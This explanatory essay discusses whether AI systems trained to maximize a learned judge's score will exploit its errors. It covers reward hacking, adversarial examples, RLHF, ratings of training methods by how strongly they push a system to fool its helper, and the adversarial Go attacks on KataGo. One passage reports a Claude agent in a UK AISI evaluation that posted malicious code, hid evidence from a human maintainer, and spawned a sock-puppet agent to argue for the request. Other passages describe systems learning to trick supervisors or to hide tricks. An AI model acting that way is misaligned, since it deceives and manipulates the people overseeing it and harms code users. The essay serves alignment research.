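Some alignment researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody should build a system that aims to find the plan an evaluator rates highest. Suppose a system designs bridges and an evaluator predicts how safe each design is. If the system aims for a high rating, a design that exploits an error in the evaluator's model of steel is as good as a safe bridge, and may be easier to find. A system that aims to design a safe bridge has no reason to look for that error. The two systems might behave alike when using the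 same evaluator to compare a few drafts, but they behave differently as they search through more designs.

On this view, even an evaluator for a goal as simple as planting flowers has errors that a strong planner could find, so simplifying the goal does not solve the problem. A more capable evaluator may not solve it either if the planner also improves and targets the evaluator's weak points.

Gradient ascent on an image is the extreme case of optimizing only for a score, and it fails even for "starfish", a much simpler concept than human approval. An AI system that aims only for high ratings from a learned judge could fail in the same way. A system can be trained on ratings without ending up with that aim, just as a student can learn from exams and then care about the subject. But training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the judge, so this distinction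 offers only partial protection. There is also no established way to give a system the right aim and confirm that it has it, and checking would need a reliable judge too.

Grace doubts that useful systems have to search so hard. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a large set of learned responses, without looking for strange new ways to do it. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for tasks such as driving a car. But they argue that a system that achieves a goal all of humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it. So the danger grows with the difficulty of the task, and the analogy with image search is weakest for work people already know how to do.

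### Which training methods put pressure on the judge?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this worry to specific training methods. Many plans for making AI safe use a *helper*, a model that helps train or check the main system. The table gives Gleave and colleagues' subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

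| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI models help people judge the system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model imitates the result | High | Low | Medium |
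| Auditing tools that test the system but do not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training a system on a learned judge's score creates strong pressure to fool the judge. Training it to imitate humans creates little such pressure, but reaches only about human performance. Developers also create some pressure to fool an auditing tool if they use its results to decide when to stop a training run or change the run's settings, because they are then selecting systems partly by the tool's score. Researchers can overfit to a test set in much the same way.

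More capable judges may still be exploitable, as Gleave and colleagues' work on Go suggests. They trained a program that won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation that went into KataGo. Letting KataGo search more positions before each move made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The same strategy worked against two other Go programs.

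KataGo was an opponent in these games, not a judge of someone else's work. But Go programs are built to withstand opponents, so the games are still strong evidence that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues estimated a 20 percent chance that developers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it later, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. They counted the problem as solved once nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

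They also warn that a system under human supervision may learn to trick its supervisors. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described such behaviour in public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

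Field presents this as an example of AI systems learning to game the process that grades them, and reports Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that RLHF rewards high scores instead of real help. The case fits this worry because the agent tried to get a person's approval without offering something that deserved it. It does not show that the agent exploited a reward model or that RLHF caused the deception. It is also only one case, and Field does not draw the analogy to the image experiments.

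### How closely does training resemble an image search?

The most obvious difference is that RLHF usually can't follow the judge's gradient into the answer, as an image search follows it into the pixels, because text consists of separate words or word pieces. Instead, it tries answers and uses only their scores to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Searching without gradients is less efficient, but that does not make the judge safe, since random changes to single colour values were enough to fool OpenCLIP.

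In an image, thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large rise in the score. This explanation of adversarial examples carries over poorly to text, because replacing a word is never invisible in that way. A short text also has fewer free choices than an image, but this matters less than the size of each change. There are about 10^2,349 possible texts of 500 word pieces with a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 10^362,500 possible images of 224×224 pixels, both far too many to search exhaustively.

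RLHF also trains one set of weights for many prompts, so a trick that works for a single prompt helps little. This favours features that raise the score on almost every prompt, such as the saturated colours that appeared when Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv2. Developers may notice these more easily than a different pattern in every output, but each one affects far more outputs.

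### Can people retrain the judge in time?

Every frozen scorer in the image experiments keeps its errors throughout the search. Developers training an AI system can instead collect new human ratings during training and use them to update the judge. The judge then needs to be accurate only on the answers the system currently gives, not on every possible input. If the system starts exploiting an error in the judge, people rate those answers badly, and the updated judge stops rewarding them.

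This is a serious objection to statement 4. It makes robustness a question of how much work correction takes, because a judge that is easy to fool will need more rounds of it. The work could be small if each correction also fixes similar errors, or too much to be practical if people have to correct every trick separately. Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining classifiers on fooling images helped a great deal on ImageNet but not at all on handwritten digits.

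Retraining also depends on people noticing the trick. Gleave and colleagues point out that a system may exploit the judge faster than people can correct it, and that scalable oversight does not protect against an output that fools both the human and the AI models helping that human. Late corrections may also teach a system to hide the trick instead of abandoning it. Developers could reduce that risk by returning to an earlier version of the system whenever they find a trick and repeating the training with the corrected judge, though this requires extra training.

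### Is there a prior for text or plans?

A language model that has learned to imitate human text is a prior over text, much as a diffusion model is a prior over images. RLHF often keeps the system close to this starting model with a KL penalty. If p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

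q(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

EnergyDPS samples images from a distribution of the same form. When β is large, the result is close to ordinary sampling, and as β approaches zero, it approaches pure maximization. Training can therefore fall anywhere between the face generator in Grace's example and the face maximizer in Jenner and Treutlein's.

The change from one to the other can be abrupt. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in a billion times and a good answer otherwise, and the worthless answer scores 10 points higher than the good ones. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the worthless answer's relative frequency by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it still appears only about 2 times in 100,000. With β = 0.4, the factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and the worthless answer makes up almost 99 percent of the output.

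Real training would probably never sample an answer that rare, so it might miss the flaw that the formula exploits. It could still reach that flaw through a series of less unusual answers, each scoring a little higher than the last.

Priors are less helpful for plans than for images. The available examples are mostly plans that people have written down or carried out. If developers want a better plan than these, a penalty on unusual plans discourages it along with plans that merely fool the judge, because both are improbable under the prior. FuseDream had similar trouble with BigGAN's prior when captions combined two objects.

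Developers could build the prior from simulated consequences instead of human records. A model would generate realistic courses of events, and a judge would steer it towards good ones. The system would not be limited to plans that people have already thought of. If it failed, it would probably choose a realistic plan whose bad outcome the judge had missed, rather than a meaningless plan. The judge would have to stay accurate as the plans became less familiar, so its training would have to keep up with the planner's.

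### Is the scorer at fault, or the search?

Fort and Whitaker attribute much of the failure to searches that ignore the structure of natural images. Direct Ascent Synthesis gets recognizable pictures from the same CLIP models that yield adversarial patterns when the search is over raw pixels, so the models must contain the information needed for a picture.

The FARE encoder points to the scorer instead, because there adversarial training alone made the same search produce a recognizable image instead of noise.

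The failure happens only when the scorer overrates a bad input and the search reaches it. Changing either the scorer or the search can prevent it, so neither alone fully explains it. Fort and Whitaker's remedy may be enough for making images, because a person can choose a search that avoids the scorer's errors.

Direct Ascent Synthesis is less reassuring for an AI system that gains from every additional point, because a pixel search reached a much higher CLIP score in the comparison by D'Orazio and colleagues. Higher-scoring images therefore existed that the layered search had not reached. A stronger optimizer might find them, especially if it can choose its own way of searching. But a good output can sometimes score about as well as an adversarial one, as FuseDream's white cat did, and a search that finds the good one first may gain little by leaving it.

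The scorer therefore matters more as the search gets stronger, but adversarial training protects mainly against changes about as large as those it covered. Gleave and colleagues prefer to seek training methods that still work when the judge has exploitable errors, because years of work on robustness had brought only modest progress. They also raise the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, which are just harder to find because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. If so, replacing the learned judge with a human one would not remove the problem.

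Christiano expects that improving the judge, and fixing ways to get a high score without doing the task, will help for the next few generations of models, according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling systems far more capable than people.
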